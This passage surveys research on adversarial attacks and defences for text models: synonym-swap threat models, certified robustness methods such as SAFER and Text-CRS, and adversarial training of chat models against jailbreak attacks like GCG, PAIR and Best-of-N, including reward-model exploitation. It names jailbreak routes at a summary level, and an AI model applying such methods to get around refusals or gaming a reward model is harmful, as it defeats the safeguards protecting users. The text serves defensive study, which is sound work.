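Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, give a compact definition for word swaps. Each word $x$ has a synonym list $S_x$, which includes the word itself. For a text $X$ of $L$ words $x_1, \dots, x_L$, the perturbation set is

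$$S_X = \{X' : \|X' - X\|_0 \le R,\; x'_i \in S_{x_i} \text{ for every } i\}.$$

The expression $\|X' - X\|_0$ counts the positions at which the two texts have different words. The attacker may replace at most $R$ words, each only with something from that word's own list. The rule forbids all other changes, including adding, deleting and reordering words.

In a text of 20 words with 8 synonyms each, every position has 9 options, so without a limit on the number of changes the set contains $9^{20}$ texts, or about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$. Checking them all at a million texts a second would take about 385,000 years. If at most $R = 2$ words can change, the set contains the original, $20 \times 8 = 160$ texts with one change, and $190 \times 64 = 12{,}160$ texts with two, because there are 190 ways to choose two positions and 64 ways to fill them. The total is 12,321 texts, which would take about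 a hundredth of a second to check at the same rate.

Ye and colleagues don't use this reduction, since they let the attacker change every word. Real texts are also longer than 20 words. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used long film reviews from IMDB. With at most eight synonyms per word, the median review had $10^{31}$ allowed versions and the review with the most had $10^{271}$.

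Jia and colleagues based their lists on the rules of GeneticAttack but changed one. GeneticAttack, like the standard version of TextFooler, checked each new swap against the altered text, so changing one word could allow or forbid a change elsewhere. When the set of allowed changes shifts during the attack, it is hard to define and even harder to prove anything about. Jia and colleagues therefore checked every swap against the original sentence and let the attacker replace each word only once.

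Jia and colleagues found that making the model treat synonyms as the same word would destroy too much information, because the synonym lists overlap. A word shares a list with its neighbour, which shares another with the next word, and so on. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 would end up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

A synonym list is a crude stand-in for "means the same", but replacing it with a similarity score from even a good language model would make proof impossible. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) explains why in its defense of distance limits on images, written as ℓp norms. If a second model decides which changes count as small, an attacker may be able to fool both models at once, and a proof that relies on the second model would then guarantee nothing. Text researchers already have reason to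 worry, since Chiang and Lee found that the usual sentence-similarity filter scores antonyms about as highly as synonyms. The lists in SAFER also come from a learned model, but the researchers fix them before any attack begins, and a person can read them and remove bad entries.

### Proof without checking every variant

A certificate has to cover all $10^{31}$ versions of a review without checking each one. Jia and colleagues do this with interval bound propagation, which tracks ranges of numbers through the network instead of single values.

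Suppose three words on the same list have these invented two-number vectors: "superb" is (3, 1), "outstanding" is (2.5, 2.5) and "wondrous" is (1, 1.5). The first number ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 1 to 2.5, so these ranges form a box that contains all three words. If the classifier scores a word as twice its first number minus its second, nothing in the box can score below $2 \times 1 - 2.5 = -0.5$.

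For a model that sums the scores of its words, the program finds the lowest possible score at each position and adds them. The 20-word text above then requires checking 180 word vectors instead of $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ sentences. In a network with several layers, the output ranges of one layer become the input ranges of the next. If the correct label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest possible score, no combination of allowed swaps can change the prediction.

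The three words score 5, 2.5 and 0.5, so the true minimum is 0.5. The bound is lower, at −0.5, because it comes from a corner of the box, (1, 2.5), that matches no word. If the classifier labels any score above 0 positive, the program can't certify this word even though every option on the list is safe, so a failed certificate doesn't mean that an attack exists.

Such gaps grow from layer to layer, so Jia and colleagues trained their classifiers both to label correctly and to keep the ranges narrow. They also adjusted the word vectors during training so that the words on each list fit more neatly into a box. The table shows their results for one type of network on 1,000 film reviews. The attack uses GeneticAttack's search, restricted to the allowed set.

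| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered copies added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

(The abstract that Jia and colleagues published in the conference proceedings gives 12% and 41% for the first two kinds of training.)

An attack can miss a damaging change and a certificate can fail to verify a safe text, so true robust accuracy lies between the two columns. For the network trained with interval bounds, the columns differ by 0.8 percentage points. For the network trained on altered copies, true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%, and a better attack might lower the upper figure. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took over three hours.

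In exchange, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. Mangal and colleagues argue that this trade-off isn't necessary in theory, as long as inputs with different correct labels are far enough apart that their allowed variants never overlap. For text, that depends heavily on the lists of allowed substitutes. "The acting is good" and "The acting is bad" differ by one word, so limiting the number of changes won't keep them separate, and the list for "good" has to exclude "bad".

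Interval bounds also work poorly on larger networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no result for them on BERT because the ranges widen exponentially with depth and become too loose to use.

Ye and colleagues get round this by ignoring the network's internals. Their system makes many copies of the incoming text, replaces each word in each copy with a random pick from a list of up to 100 related words, classifies every copy and returns the most common label. Hauser and colleagues' defence is similar and uses eight random copies, but it offers no proof.

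The proof in SAFER relies on the overlap between these replacement lists. If "superb" and "outstanding" have almost the same replacements, then swapping one for the other barely changes the random copies, and so barely changes the vote. Let $q_x$ be the smallest share of its replacement list that the word $x$ has in common with any of its synonyms. An attacker who changes up to $R$ words can then move the vote share of any label by at most

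$$q_X = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{R} q_{x_{i_j}},$$

where the product runs over the $R$ words with the smallest overlaps. The attacker could take that much from the winning label and give the same amount to the runner-up, so the certificate holds if the winner leads by more than $2q_X$.

Suppose 93% of the votes on a review are positive and 7% are negative. The attacker may change two words, and the two smallest overlaps are 0.90 and 0.95, so $q_X = 1 - 0.855 = 0.145$. The lead is 0.86, which exceeds the required $2q_X = 0.29$, so no permitted pair of swaps can flip the label. If the attacker may instead change 20 words with overlaps of 0.95 each, the required lead rises to about 1.28, but even a unanimous vote gives a lead of only 1.

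That makes it surprising that SAFER can certify long reviews with no limit on the number of changes. It can because of how Ye and colleagues build the replacement lists. When a word and all the words linked to it through chains of synonyms total 100 or fewer, the whole group becomes the replacement list for each of its members. The overlap is then exactly 1, so only swapping words in larger groups reduces the lead.

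On BERT, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of the film reviews. Their method, SAFER, also has a drawback, since large groups mix largely unrelated words. In tests on a smaller network, raising the maximum list length from 20 to 100 increased certified accuracy from 65.58% to 81.16% and hardly affected accuracy on unaltered reviews. Raising it to 1,000 cut accuracy on unaltered reviews to 67.54%. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* attributes a drop in SAFER's accuracy on unaltered text from 96% to 82% to the forced links between unrelated words.

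Two defences that share a formula may still face different tests. When Ye and colleagues reran the method of Jia and colleagues on film reviews with their own synonym lists, its certified accuracy was 79.74% instead of 74.2%. The causal-intervention paper, whose comparison includes SAFER, certifies 76.45% of film reviews and puts its nearest rival about seven points lower, far below the figure Ye and colleagues report. Different lists or training could explain these gaps, so a certified accuracy copied from one paper into another's table may have been measured on a different perturbation set.

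### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only substitutions from the lists. A misspelling, an added sentence, a deleted word or a synonym missing from the lists can still change the predicted label. Ye and colleagues leave such attacks to future work, and Jia and colleagues do the same for insertions and deletions. A later method, Text-CRS, certifies some of these changes.

Ye and colleagues report that TextFooler cut an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%, and conclude that their own system's accuracy under attack must be at least 87.35%. That conclusion holds only if the attack keeps to their lists of allowed substitutes, a condition that is easy to overlook. Words on those lists must have a similarity of at least 0.8, while TextFooler's usual threshold is 0.5, so many ordinary TextFooler swaps would fall outside the proof.

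Each certificate also covers only a single text. Mangal and colleagues show how to get a broader statement from a random sample of texts. The share that the model both labels correctly and certifies estimates a lower bound on the model's accuracy on new texts from the same source, whichever allowed changes an attacker makes. The bound applies only to that source, so a filter certified on film reviews has no such bound for scam messages, and even one certified on last year's scams has none for a new kind of scam.

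An operator can also compute certificates on live traffic, and either reject a text without one or send it to a human. But the text may already be altered when it arrives, and a certificate then helps only if the rules would allow changing it back to the attacker's original. Ye and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that if one word is on another's list, the reverse is also true. Nearest-neighbour lists such as those of Jia and colleagues needn't be symmetric. For example, "perfect" could be among the eight nearest neighbours of "spotless" even if eight other words are closer to "perfect" than "spotless" is. A live certificate also doesn't show that the label is right, because a text that the filter misjudged from the start can get one too.

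SAFER's guarantee is also statistical, because it estimates the vote from a finite number of random copies. Ye and colleagues give 1% as an example of an acceptable error rate. Mangal and colleagues note that public rankings of image defences usually require 99.9% confidence.

The proof also assumes that the list is right. If the list paired "good" with "bad", certifying a model on it would prove that the model ignores the difference, and a buyer who saw only the percentage would mistake this defect for a strength. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a similar problem with images, where small changes within the allowed distance alter what people see. A model trained to be robust within that distance agreed with human labellers on 60% of the pictures that a program had changed in this way, and on 12% of those changed by hand,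 which is no better than guessing.

### When failure on a small set carries over

One argument for bounded sets holds even if no real attacker obeys the bounds. If the set $S$ lies inside a larger set $T$, every damaging text in $S$ is also in $T$, so robust accuracy on $T$ can't be higher than on $S$. A model that fails on some of the 12,321 texts with at most two changes also fails against an attacker who can choose from all $1.2 \times 10^{19}$. Carlini and colleagues apply this reasoning to images. They consider it "almost certainly the case" that a model which fails within the usual distance limit would also fail under more realistic rules. They concede that the limit is "highly limited" and doesn't match real threats, and that passing the test doesn't make a model safe under the realistic rules.

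Attackers who misspell words or pad a message with filler produce a different set of altered texts from those who swap synonyms, not a larger set that contains it. The two sets may share only the unaltered original, and a model can fail on synonyms but handle "diiirty", or the reverse. The nested argument applies only to an attacker who can make every change the synonym-swapper can, and perhaps others.

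The set of permitted texts is also only one part of a threat model. An attacker who can write anything may still have no access to confidence scores and only ten attempts. Such an attacker could send the damaging synonym swap, but the tests by Na and colleagues suggest they have little chance of finding it. So failure on the small set shows that a damaging text exists for the realistic attacker too, but not that the attacker will find it.

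The argument also doesn't apply to failures caused by swaps that change the meaning, because those swaps lie outside any realistic set of meaning-preserving changes.

### A research problem or a threat?

Athalye and colleagues give two definitions of an adversarial example in the slides for the 2018 talk on *Obfuscated Gradients*. The first is any input crafted to fool a neural network, which they label "Correct definition. Hard to formalize." The second is a misclassified input within a small distance of a given one, which they label "Not complete. Easy to formalize." A diagram shows the second as a small region inside the first, and synonym-swap tests belong in that region.

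Olsson (2019), in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, thinks the trouble starts when people treat work on the second definition as a description of criminals. She considers adversarial examples well worth studying but finds most of the reasons people give for worrying about them "overly literal". She sees them as a proof of concept, because researchers find small damaging changes so easily that a system is certainly unsafe if its safety depends on its classifier never making an obvious mistake. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a later talk, Carlini says much the same about a well-known picture of a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole. He says nobody is going to do that to a cat, but the picture points to something fundamental about how these models behave.

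On this view, a single valid swap that flips a label is enough evidence, and a 90% success rate adds little. The rate matters once researchers use the test to measure progress, and so does the quality of the swaps behind it.

Progress on a simplified problem may miss failures just outside it. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review*, a 2018 essay on the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, compares the field to people who prove thoroughly that the key is not under the streetlight, only to find it just outside the lit area. The essay rejects the reply that researchers could solve the simple problem now and generalise later, because attacks give only an upper bound on a model's robustness and one defence after another turned out weaker than its developers had reported. This objection applies to robustness measured by attacks, but much less to certificates, which give a lower bound. In the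 work of Jia and colleagues, the two bounds were close, at 74.2% and 75.0%.

In his slides *Limitations of Threat Modeling in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tramèr (2019) makes a more damaging objection, because it applies to certificates as well. He calls robustness to small, bounded noise a "toy" problem that is worth solving only if it yields new insights or techniques, and warns that "overfitting to the toy problem happens and is harmful". For example, an image classifier trained against one kind of bounded noise was right on 96% of clean pictures and 70% of pictures with that noise, but on only 16% with a second kind of noise and 9% after small rotations and shifts. Training on several kinds of change at once worked poorly. He adds that the highest robustness claims in the literature, one of them certified, used limits so generous that they allowed changes to what the picture shows.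 Choosing the right limit, he says, would take a formal model of what people see as similar, and anyone who had one would probably already have solved computer vision. Similarly, anyone with a formal model of what people read as synonymous would probably be close to solving language understanding.

Mangal and colleagues reply that the methods extend to changes outside the original set. For instance, researchers have described rotations by a few numbers and then bounded those numbers, so that the old proofs apply to rotations too. Mangal and colleagues also cite findings that training against bounded noise sometimes helps against other changes, and brings benefits unrelated to attacks, such as models that transfer better to new tasks. Tramèr looks at how far robustness itself carries over and finds that it does so poorly, while much of the case that Mangal and colleagues make is about techniques.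 Jia and colleagues claimed less for their own bounded set than either side of the dispute might suggest, calling robustness to it a "necessary (but not sufficient)" property of models that truly understand language.

The case for solving the simple problem first remains unproven. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, which Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that even robustness to small bounded changes remains largely unsolved. They still say that the bounded set lets researchers compare methods numerically, which is much harder with chat models because an attacker can use almost any input.

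Tramèr's slides end with four questions for deciding whether the standard test describes a threat. Is there an adversary? Must they succeed on an input that somebody else chose, rather than picking an easier one? Do they have the access to the model that the test gives them? Must the altered input keep its meaning or look the same? Unless every answer is yes, he says, the test is the wrong threat model. A fake reviewer fails the second question because another review will do just as well. A student with a particular essay to hand in passes the first, second and fourth, and also the third if they can run the teacher's detector at home. Tramèr found one clear match among security uses, ad blockers that judge web pages by their appearance, and suggested looking at phishing and the removal of banned content. In those cases the attacker has to fool the software without spoiling the result for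 the people who use it.

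## Does robustness to synonym swaps protect against other attacks?

Much of the dispute over synonym-swap tests depends on whether robustness carries over to other attacks. If a model that withstands synonym swaps also withstands misspellings, padding and rewording, the test is a useful stand-in for real attacks, and it hardly matters that few attackers swap synonyms. Otherwise, a platform may learn very little about its own spammers from a good score. The argument about nested sets doesn't settle this, because it concerns failures and gives no reason to expect success on one set to carry over to a different one.

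Experiments so far suggest that robustness transfers to a limited degree between attacks that edit existing words in similar ways, but poorly to attacks that insert new text or rewrite a request in fresh, natural language. The most direct test would be to train a model on synonym swaps alone and then run a new attack of another kind against it, but none of the studies below does this.

### Eight kinds of change instead of one

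Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, argue that testing a model against a single attack isn't enough to measure its robustness. Their toolkit, RobTest, makes eight kinds of change. Three alter characters, using typos, lookalike characters or spellings that sound the same. Three alter words, using dictionary synonyms, replacements that fit the context, or changed endings such as "watched" for "watch". The last two rearrange a sentence's syntax or add irrelevant text at the end.

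RobTest also labels each kind of text change by who would plausibly produce it, assigning synonyms only to ordinary users and irrelevant added text only to malicious attackers. On this view, a synonym test mainly measures whether a model handles the different ways ordinary users phrase things.

For each kind, RobTest alters a growing share of the text, from 5% to 60%, and makes at least 100 versions of each text at each level. It reports a worst-case score, the share of texts on which the model got every version right, and an average score, the average share of versions it got right. On film-review sentences, the RoBERTa model classified 95.3% of the unaltered texts correctly. With 5% random typos, its average score was 90.1% and its worst-case score was 35.5%. With 30% typos, its average score was 65.5% and its worst-case score was 0.4%. At high levels, most attacks push the worst-case score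 close to zero, so it is no longer useful for comparing models.

These attacks are fairly weak. When RobTest used the model's confidence scores to choose which words to misspell, the worst-case score at 5% was 66.3%, much higher than with random typos. Chen and colleagues suggest that this attack searched less widely because it tried changes to only a few important words. A longer search would probably lower the scores for both attacks.

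They combine the levels into one score, starting from the most heavily altered texts:

$$V_t = \beta V_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the model's score at level $t$ and $V_1 = \theta_1$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the 5% level makes up half of the final score and the 10% level a quarter. The reason for this weighting is that lightly altered texts are more often valid. Human annotators accepted only 20.0% of the texts altered by a synonym attack, 25.5% of those with contextual replacements and 31.5% of those with typos. The paper advises a smaller $\beta$ to emphasise heavily altered texts in high-stakes uses, but in the formula a smaller $\beta$ does the opposite.

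The model's scores varied widely across the kinds of change, and robustness to changed word endings didn't guarantee robustness to typos. But a larger RoBERTa model did better than the smaller one on all eight kinds, so different kinds of robustness may partly rise together. The paper acknowledges that the larger model may simply have been better at the task, and comparing two models can't separate these explanations. Neither model had been trained to resist any of these changes, so the comparison also can't show how training against one kind affects robustness to the others.

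### Synonym defences facing other word attacks

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) test this more directly in *Text-CRS*. They ran SAFER and CISS, the causal-intervention method, on texts altered by other attacks. Both defences were designed to certify robustness to synonym swaps. The table shows the average share of altered texts that each defence classified correctly. For TextFooler, and throughout the Text-CRS column, a text counts only if the defence also certified it.

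| Attack | What it does | SAFER | CISS | Text-CRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Swaps synonyms | 86.5% | 57.5% | 88.0% |
| WordReorder | Reorders neighbouring words | 80.0% | 65.5% | 86.9% |
| SynonymInsert | Adds synonyms of words already in the text | 71.8% | 58.0% | 79.3% |
| BAE-Insert | Adds words that BERT predicts | 75.7% | 59.1% | 77.1% |
| InputReduction | Deletes unimportant words | 66.8% | 54.3% | 77.1% |

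(The CISS column and the BAE-Insert row cover only BERT classifiers.)

SAFER got between 67% and 80% of the texts right under attacks it wasn't built for, but those attacks targeted an ordinary classifier, not SAFER itself. Zhang and colleagues kept only the texts that fooled that classifier, so it scored 0% by construction. Attacks often exploit quirks of one particular model, so a second ordinary classifier, trained separately, would probably also have got many of these texts right. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of SAFER's score comes from its defence.

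### Certificates for reordering, insertion and deletion

Like SAFER, Text-CRS takes a vote over randomly altered copies of a text, but it changes the randomness to suit the attack. It represents a text as a fixed number of slots and tracks the vector in each slot separately from the order of the slots, so every word-level edit is a change to the vectors, the order, or both.

For synonyms, Text-CRS picks close replacements more often than distant ones, so "good" becomes "excellent" more often than "admirable". For reordering, it shuffles words at random within groups. Insertion fills the slots at the end of the row with new vectors and then moves them into place, so Text-CRS shuffles the whole text and adds random noise to every vector. Deletion blanks some slots and moves them to the end, so Text-CRS shuffles the text and blanks each word with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%.

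Each certificate has a radius, the largest change it covers. For reordering, the radius is

$$\lambda\,(p_A - p_B),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the groups, $p_A$ is the winning label's share of the vote and $p_B$ is the runner-up's. Suppose the groups have 100 words and the vote is 90% to 10%. The radius is then 80, which means that the distances all the words move may add up to at most 80 places. Swapping every neighbouring pair in a 50-word text moves each word one place, for a total of 50, so the certificate covers it. Moving the first word to the end shifts that word 49 places and the other 49 words one place each. The total is 98, so the certificate doesn't cover this single move.

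Zhang and colleagues report a small loss of accuracy. Averaged over four kinds of edit, three datasets and two types of network, the best certified accuracy was 90.2%, against 91.22% for ordinary classifiers on unaltered text. That average uses the best of three noise levels for each combination and doesn't require the certificate to cover any particular number of edits. More noise lets a certificate cover larger changes but usually lowers accuracy. With the strongest noise against insertions, certified accuracy on film reviews was 84.0% for BERT and 71.4% for an older type of network, compared with ordinary accuracies of 91.52% and 86.17%.

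The loss of accuracy may also be larger on other tasks. To defend against insertions and deletions, Text-CRS shuffles all the words, so the classifier can learn almost nothing from their order. This matters little for news topics and product reviews, where the choice of words usually reveals the label. A filter that must distinguish "he threatened her" from "she threatened him" would lose much more accuracy.

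Text-CRS covers a wider range of attacks than earlier word certificates, but it may not cover the ones evaders favour. Each inserted word uses up part of the certified radius, so the long filler in ROCKET, the simple attack from Advbench, would probably exceed it. Zhang and colleagues also leave out misspellings because they say spell checkers easily fix them, but spell checkers did not easily fix the human-written misspellings that Le and colleagues tested.

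### Training on one attack and testing on others

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained models against one attack at a time and then ran new searches against them with several other attacks. They used three kinds of model that score text: retrievers, which find passages that may answer a query; rerankers, which put those passages in order; and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers. Success is easy to define for these models. An attack that edits a text has worked if an irrelevant passage ranks first, or if an answer that people had rejected scores higher than the one they had chosen.

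The attacks that edit text make random changes to characters and words, swap word pieces using the model's internals (HotFlip), or swap words using another language model's suggestions (BERT-Attack). Another attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text and counts as successful if the score rises at all. For retrievers and rerankers, a further attack inserts the query into irrelevant passages.

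The table gives results for reward models trained at medium strength. Each cell shows the attack success rate, with the average number of rounds of edits in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 rounds.

| Training | Random edits | HotFlip swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Random edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
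| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Small changes to word vectors | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted text | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| All except paraphrases | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Training against HotFlip also made random edits less effective, and training against random edits helped against HotFlip to a lesser extent. Neither helped much against inserted sentences. On rerankers, training against random edits slightly raised the success rate of sentence insertion, from 21.1% to 23.0%, while training on inserted text cut it to 0.20%. Training on inserted text did almost nothing against edits for retrievers and rerankers.

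Training on paraphrases taught the models to give similar scores to texts with the same meaning, but it helped least against the edits. This suggests that robustness is not mainly a matter of ignoring changes that preserve meaning. However, the paraphrases came from a language model and the training did not search for damaging ones, which may partly explain the result.

The language-model swaps most resemble the word-swap attacks discussed earlier, and they succeeded at least 96% of the time regardless of training. Training raised the number of rounds they needed, at most from 49 to 83. But these swaps don't have to preserve meaning. In one published example, 113 swaps turned half of a passage about trees into sentences about coffee, to make it rank first for a query about caffeine. In another, the swaps turned the end of a harmful answer into something close to a refusal, so the reward model's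 higher score was partly justified. Tamber and colleagues did not test swaps from a synonym list.

Each search could run for 512 rounds with 256 candidate texts per round, or about 131,000 candidates. With one-sixteenth of that budget, a retriever trained against random edits seemed much more robust than it did under the full search. A study with a small budget could therefore report that robustness had carried over when the attack had only stopped too soon. An attacker on a live platform would have a much smaller budget, and for that attacker the extra rounds an attack needs might matter more than the final success rate.

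The researchers also used the reward models to train chat models to give high-scoring answers. A chat model can exploit mistakes in the scoring, which is an attack that none of the training methods imitated. Another language model compared answers from chat models trained with ordinary reward models and with reward models trained on the combined attacks. It preferred the answers from the combined training about 46% of the time and those from the ordinary training 39–43%, with the rest ties. The gain is small, and no people judged the answers. But the gain also appeared with a reward model whose loss on ordinary data was worse than normal, so better scoring in general doesn't seem to explain it. This is the study's best sign that robustness can carry over to an attack nobody specified in advance.

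### Small changes to word vectors

Researchers who work on chat models also rely on robustness carrying over from one attack to another. They want a model to keep refusing harmful requests even when somebody alters the prompt. One automated attack, GCG, searches for a string of characters to add to the end of a request. Each search takes thousands of runs of the model, so using GCG in training requires a great deal of computation.

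Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, instead train against changes to the vectors that represent the prompt. The attack replaces $E(v_i)$, the vector for the $i$-th token, with $E(v_i) + \delta_i$, keeping the size of each $\delta_i$ below a limit $\varepsilon$ of 5–10% of the average vector size. It takes ten steps towards the $\delta$ that makes a harmful answer most likely. Training then adjusts the model to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under that change. This needs about 299 times less computation than an earlier method that trained on GCG strings.

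These changes needn't reach any other word's vector, unlike Jia and colleagues' boxes, and they never add words to the prompt. Experiments therefore have to show whether robustness to them protects against GCG.

The first experiments looked good. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 10% of the time on one version of the Zephyr model, compared with 40% on the version trained on GCG strings. One version of Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model resisted every GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN attack that the researchers ran. Fine-tuning without the vector changes did not improve robustness, so the improvement came from those changes.

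But each test used only 40 harmful requests, and no successes in 40 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between resistance to vector changes and resistance to GCG. Their $p$-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation comes from just four models, all versions of Google's Gemma. They also found that their models and the one trained on GCG strings tended to refuse requests phrased as commands, as in the training data, but to accept them when phrased as polite questions.

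Some later work supports the idea that robustness carries over within one kind of attack. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical and practical evidence from Fu and colleagues (2025) that training on added strings of one length protects against added strings whose length grows with the square of the training length. This evidence doesn't cover attacks that add no string, such as a polite question.

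In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested a slightly modified version of vector training on Meta's Llama 3 8B, using 100 harmful requests and a wider range of attacks. Best-of-N tries many randomly altered versions of a request. Inpainting uses a language model that works backwards from an answer to write natural prompts likely to lead to it. The table shows attack success rates. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any attack worked, including repeating the original request.

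| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Vector changes | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Natural prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Natural prompts and vector changes | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Vector training stopped nearly all GCG and Best-of-N attacks, but natural prompts still succeeded 88% of the time. *MixAT* (2025), which adds attacks on the actual words to the vector changes, did only somewhat better. Training on natural prompts alone had the opposite weakness, with Best-of-N still succeeding 88% of the time.

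Hu and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing two kinds of harmful prompt. GCG strings exploit one model's quirks and rarely work on others. Natural prompts work on many models because the models all learned from data in which similar text would lead to similar answers. Training within a small distance of a fixed list of requests protects against attacks that exploit a model's quirks, but it doesn't cover most of the ways a person might phrase a harmful request.

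The paper's combined method cut the overall attack success rate to 36%, though its training prompts came from the same kind of generator as the inpainting attack. The main comparison leaves out translations and requests in the past tense, two simple ways around refusals that the paper gives as motivation. It also includes only standard attacks, so an attack designed around the defence could well succeed more than 36% of the time. The defence also made the model less likely to answer harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Its score on a test of such requests fell from 66.0% to 46.4%, the same drop as with vector changes alone.

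## Are unrestricted attacks written by people a better test?

Synonym lists and edit limits let researchers reuse the original text's label. A test can also have no original text. Attackers then submit whatever they like, and people decide the correct label afterwards.

Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed a contest for unrestricted attacks in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018). It uses images, but most of its rules would also suit text.

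### Any input that people agree on

Defenders enter a program that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers receive the program's full code and look for a picture that plainly shows one of the two but that the program labels as the other. They may alter a photograph pixel by pixel, rotate it, or try ordinary photographs, and a single confident mistake is enough to defeat the defence.

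Human judges replace the similarity rule. At least three people rate whether each submitted picture shows a bird and whether it shows a bicycle, on a four-step scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". A definite answer means the judge is confident no other judge would guess the opposite. The picture counts only if every judge definitely sees one of the two things and definitely doesn't see the other. The bird or bicycle must also be real, in full view and large enough to fill half the picture, so a toy bird or a sparrow half hidden by a leaf doesn't count. Defenders who still find a picture ambiguous can appeal to a review board.

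A defence that always abstained would never make a mistake, so each defence must also label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. It may abstain on anything an attacker sends. Half of the prize money goes to the first defence that survives 90 days with a bounty on it, and the other half pays attackers. The organisers publish all attacks every week, and a new defence qualifies only if it withstands every earlier attack. Because people have to judge each picture, a team can submit at most ten a day.

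Brown and colleagues give a small example of why they wanted live attackers. They planned a warm-up round with three fixed attacks, then wrote a defence of a few lines that completely stops two of them. The defence adds random noise to the picture and reports its confidence only as 0 or 1, which leaves those attacks nothing to measure. The underlying classifier is no better than before, and a person who looked at the code would soon find a way round the defence.

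They also estimate that pictures within the usual distance limit of any of 40,152 standard test photographs make up one in $10^{4494}$ of all possible pictures. Their own formula gives an even smaller share, about one in $10^{47354}$. Nearly all possible pictures are meaningless static, so the figure exaggerates how much a bounded test misses. A similar figure for text would also exaggerate, because most strings of words are nonsense.

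The contest's rules would work for text when readers can tell the right label from the words alone, as they can with a threat or an insult. A contest on fake reviews or chatbot-written essays would also need a record of who wrote each text. The rule that all judges must agree would exclude borderline abuse, which real moderators have to deal with and abusers may prefer because it is easier to deny. But the contest would fit spammers and fake reviewers, who can start from any text, much better than a synonym-swap test does.

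### People who may only swap words

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked people to do what TextFooler does. Each of 43 crowdworkers tried to make a RoBERTa sentiment classifier mislabel four film reviews. They could replace words but not add or delete any, and they had to preserve the meaning and the grammar. A web page highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier and showed its new confidence after every change. The researchers then ran four automated attacks on 170 of the 172 reviews, leaving out two for technical reasons, and had other people rate the sentiment and naturalness of the results.

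| Attacker | Reviews whose label flipped | Flipped reviews that kept their sentiment | Average queries per valid success | Reviews with more grammar errors than before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 | 34.7% |
| GeneticAttack | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 | 37.1% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 | 92.4% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 | 56.5% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 | 22.4% |

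People produced valid attacks on roughly 28% of reviews, compared with 92% for TextFooler (the product of the first two columns). Raters found most of the human texts about as natural as the automated ones, so people gained little in quality. People needed far fewer queries, but that count excludes the queries the web page made to choose which words to highlight.

TextFooler's 93% is partly due to the length of the reviews. In one review, it changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", and raters still scored the whole review as very negative because the rest of it made the writer's opinion clear. A participant working on the same review chose "simplest". Both words fooled the classifier, and neither is a good synonym for "dullest".

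The participants may not have performed at their best. The researchers expected the job to take less than an hour and paid $12.40 for it, but participants spent an average of 111 minutes on this part alone. They probably took breaks during some of that time, since completion times varied very widely. Academics with experience in language processing flipped even fewer labels than the crowdworkers.

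In easier warm-up tasks, 80% of participants' attempts fooled the classifier when they could write any review they liked, and 86% did when they could swap words without regard to meaning. These rates count every wrong prediction, valid or not. The rate fell to 49% when the researchers asked participants to preserve meaning and grammar, much as TextFooler's success rate fell when Morris and colleagues tightened its constraints. Mozes and colleagues conclude that word-level attacks may impose unrealistic constraints even on people, and suggest letting people rephrase.

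### People who write new text against a model

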